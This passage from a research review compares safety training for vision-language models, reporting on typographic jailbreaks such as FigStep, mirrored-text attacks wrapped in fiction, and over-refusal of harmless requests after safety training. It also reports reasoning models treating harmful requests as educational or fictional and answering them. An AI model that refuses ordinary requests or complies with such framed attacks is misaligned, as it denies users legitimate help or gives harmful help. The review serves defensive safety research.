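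MIRage worked less well on these models than on InternVL2.5-8B. Its SIUO score was 50.00% on Qwen2-VL and 38.32% on MiniCPM-V, where VLGuard with reasoning scored higher (49.70%). A larger InternVL model wrote the labels, which may have made them easier for InternVL2.5-8B to learn.

### Safety data for models that already reason

In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT, two models that already write out their reasoning. Their dataset, TiS, has 4,394 examples built from VLGuard and SPA-VL. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, generated the reasoning in these examples from image captions and written safety rules.

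TiS was compared with three other datasets and with a version of TiS that kept the answers but removed the reasoning. None of the TiS data came from FigStep, MSSBench or SIUO.

| Training | FigStep ASR, R1-Onevision | FigStep ASR, LLaVA-CoT | SIUO safe responses, R1-Onevision | SIUO safe responses, LLaVA-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 84.8% | 17.31% | 26.95% |
| VLGuard | 36.6% | 62.6% | 45.51% | 61.68% |
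| MIS | 68.0% | 59.6% | 41.92% | 52.10% |
| SPA-VL | 30.0% | 41.8% | 42.51% | 65.27% |
| TiS without reasoning | 20.8% | 28.6% | 63.47% | 67.66% |
| TiS with reasoning | 15.8% | 12.2% | 71.26% | 74.85% |

Reasoning helped against FigStep on both models, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the data. Without reasoning, TiS achieved 91% of the full version's reduction in successful FigStep attacks on R1-Onevision and 77% on LLaVA-CoT. On MM-SafetyBench, the version without reasoning had the lower attack success rate on both models, at 16.37% against 21.79% and 6.67% against 8.87%. That result is uncertain because another table in the paper swaps the two models' scores for the full version.

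MIS also has reasoning labels, but training R1-Onevision on it reduced FigStep's ASR only from 72.2% to 68.0%. Ding and colleagues had found that training on MIS reduced it to 0.6% on InternVL2.5-8B. The R1-Onevision experiment used lighter training, updating only a small set of added weights, and VLGuard also did worse there than in earlier studies. Even so, a dataset that teaches reasoning about images does not reliably protect against images of text.

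SPA-VL, which has no separate reasoning step, did better on FigStep than MIS or VLGuard. Lou and colleagues used its preferred answers $y^+$ and less preferred answers $y^-$ for preference training. Their method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

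where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the trained one, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other one. Some preferred answers are refusals and others are careful help, so the model gets a comparison for each request instead of one standard reply.

In nearly all the FigStep attacks that still succeeded on TiS-trained models, the judge rated the reasoning safe and only the answer unsafe. On R1-Onevision, 15.8% of attacks succeeded, and 15.6% fit this pattern. On LLaVA-CoT, the figures were 12.2% and 11.8%. Safe-looking reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer. This doesn't prove that the models recognized the harm and ignored it, because the judge can rate reasoning safe simply because it contains nothing dangerous.

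Later results with TiS are mixed. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, citing Rong and colleagues, reports that TiS training raised refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21.0% to 64.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. That is less over-refusal than VLGuard caused on the same model, but still far too much for ordinary use.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of having it copy target answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a reward model or rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

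Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SaFeR-VLM*, applied this training to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They selected 10,000 of about 159,000 examples from three safety and preference datasets, choosing those on which seven models gave inconsistent answers of middling quality. A reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer. When an answer was unsafe, the model being trained had to explain what was wrong and try again before receiving its reward.

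Two of the paper's six tests, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, come from datasets that also supplied training examples. The most relevant of the others is MM-SafetyBench, where the 3B model's safety score rose from 48.36 to 89.73. The researchers did not test the models on FigStep or pixel-optimized images. They also measured the effect of each part of the training on the 3B model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average safety score | MM-SafetyBench safety score |
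|---|---|---|
| None | 35.81 | 48.36 |
| Reward for the answer | 58.56 | 72.95 |
| Reward for the reasoning | 57.66 | 78.93 |
| Both rewards | 63.83 | 80.58 |
| Both rewards and self-correction | 70.15 | 89.73 |

Rewarding answers alone produced about two thirds of the average gain. Rewarding the reasoning and adding self-correction each contributed another 5 or 6 points. But the safety score averages separate scores for the reasoning and the answer, so better reasoning raises it even if the final answers are no safer. All the trained versions also wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with plain refusals.

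In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B to reason, give a first answer, check it against a safety policy and write a revised answer, which is the only part users see. They used supervised training on 5,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The paper gives the supervised mix as 3,000 safety and 2,000 general examples in one place and the reverse in another.

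For safety examples, the reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_s(a_1) + 1.0\,R_s(a_2)$$

where $a_1$ is the first answer, $a_2$ the revision, and $R_s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The training compares each reward $R_j$ with the others in its group, using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{s}$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1.3, 1.0, 0 and 0, the attempt that was safe throughout gets an advantage $A_j$ of about 1.24, the one that corrected an unsafe first answer gets 0.73, and the two failures get −0.98 each. The model therefore gets substantial credit for correcting an unsafe answer, and somewhat more for avoiding one.

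The hardest test, MML-Mirror, puts a request in an image as mirrored writing and surrounds it with a fictional story. These are the shares of safe responses for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for SafeWork-R1-7B, which had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning for safety. MSR-Align is another dataset with safety reasoning.

| Model or training | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Mirrored text |
|---|---|---|---|
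| SafeWork-R1-7B | 93.2% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no added training | 75.0% | 50.1% | 6.5% |
| TiS | 76.6% | 85.8% | 28.8% |
| MSR-Align | 99.6% | 98.2% | 53.7% |
| Think-Reflect-Revise | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.0% |

SafeWork-R1 and the MSR-Align model resisted nearly all FigStep requests written in ordinary text but often failed when the text was mirrored. TiS barely improved FigStep results on this model, but on the 32B version it raised the share of safe responses from 72.8% to 98.8%. The same reasoning data can therefore help one model much more than another.

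Supervised training alone brought the 7B model to 90.5% on mirrored text, while reinforcement learning alone brought it to 59.5%. Most of the gain can therefore come from the worked examples. Although the fully trained model reasoned before its first answer, on average fewer than 40% of its first answers were safe, compared with more than 90% after revision. Some of those first answers may have been unsafe because the supervised examples taught the model to write a flawed answer before correcting it.

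Checking an answer might generalize for the same reason as unlearning, since a harmful answer looks much the same however the request arrived. But anyone running the open weights could also read the first answer. The extra steps also take more compute, with responses averaging about 1,380 tokens on mirrored text, compared with 492 for the original model. Harmless questions in mirrored writing would be a useful control.

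### Everyday hazards

In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained models on dangers that a user may not have noticed. In one example, someone asks for directions to a street, and the picture shows the road is badly flooded. Their benchmark, SaLAD, has 2,013 cases, 1,070 of them unsafe. A model must name the specific danger to pass an unsafe case, so a bare refusal counts as a failure.

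The researchers trained three newer models on VLGuard, MIS and SPA-VL. They again used SPA-VL for preference training, this time with 30,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on safe cases, then on unsafe cases, from a 400-case subset.

| Training | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% / 32.0% | 100% / 33.0% | 97.5% / 28.5% |
| VLGuard | 54.5% / 29.5% | 94.5% / 43.5% | 95.5% / 19.0% |
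| MIS | 94.5% / 24.5% | 100% / 39.0% | 99.5% / 37.0% |
| SPA-VL | 100% / 41.0% | 100% / 35.0% | 99.0% / 42.5% |

Training on MIS avoided VLGuard's over-refusal but didn't reliably make models better at recognizing danger. Only SPA-VL improved accuracy on unsafe cases for all three models, and its gain on Qwen2.5-VL was 2 points. If the subset has 200 unsafe cases, differences of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance, and most of these changes are that small.

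The models seem to have more trouble noticing that a safety fact applies to a picture than knowing the fact. When asked about the relevant facts in text, they answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. These cases are not jailbreaks, but a model that misses an obvious hazard in an ordinary photograph will probably also miss one that an attacker has hidden.

### When reasoning makes models less safe

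The ability to reason does not by itself make a VLM safer. Before building TiS, Lou and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with their base models. The reasoning models' ASR was 11.5 percentage points higher on average across three jailbreak tests. For example, FigStep succeeded 84.8% of the time on LLaVA-CoT and 55.8% on its base model. Some models identified a harmful intention but then treated the request as educational or fictional and answered it.

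Results were mixed on tests where the danger comes from the situation. Kimi-VL-Thinking gave safe responses to 35.93% of SIUO's cases, up from 25.00% for its base model, while R1-Onevision fell from 29.94% to 17.31%. These models had learned to reason mainly for other tasks, so their failures aren't evidence against safety reasoning in particular, but they show that longer reasoning can help a model carry out a harmful request as well as recognize one.

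Prompting a model to reason did not work as well as training it. When Ding and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step, its attack success rate on the MIS examples with openly dangerous pictures rose from 90.03% to 95.88%. Telling it to assess safety first lowered the rate only to 70.57%.

Results from models that use image tools while reasoning are another reason for caution about what "reasoning" contributes. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a harmless visual puzzle to solve with an image tool, followed by a harmful request from MM-SafetyBench. None received extra safety training. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the tool step reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 23.8% on 202 requests. The relative reduction ranged from 17% on Llama-4-Scout to 52% on Gemma-3-12B.

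The tool never examined the harmful image, so the models did not become safer by studying it more closely. ASR on Qwen3-VL-235B stayed low, at 25.7%, even when the researchers replaced the tool's output with a blank or noisy picture. A text-only exchange before the request had almost no effect. Tian and colleagues propose that the tool step may have made refusal more likely by changing the models' internal state. Testing the same procedure on harmless requests would show whether it improves the models' judgement or only makes them more cautious.
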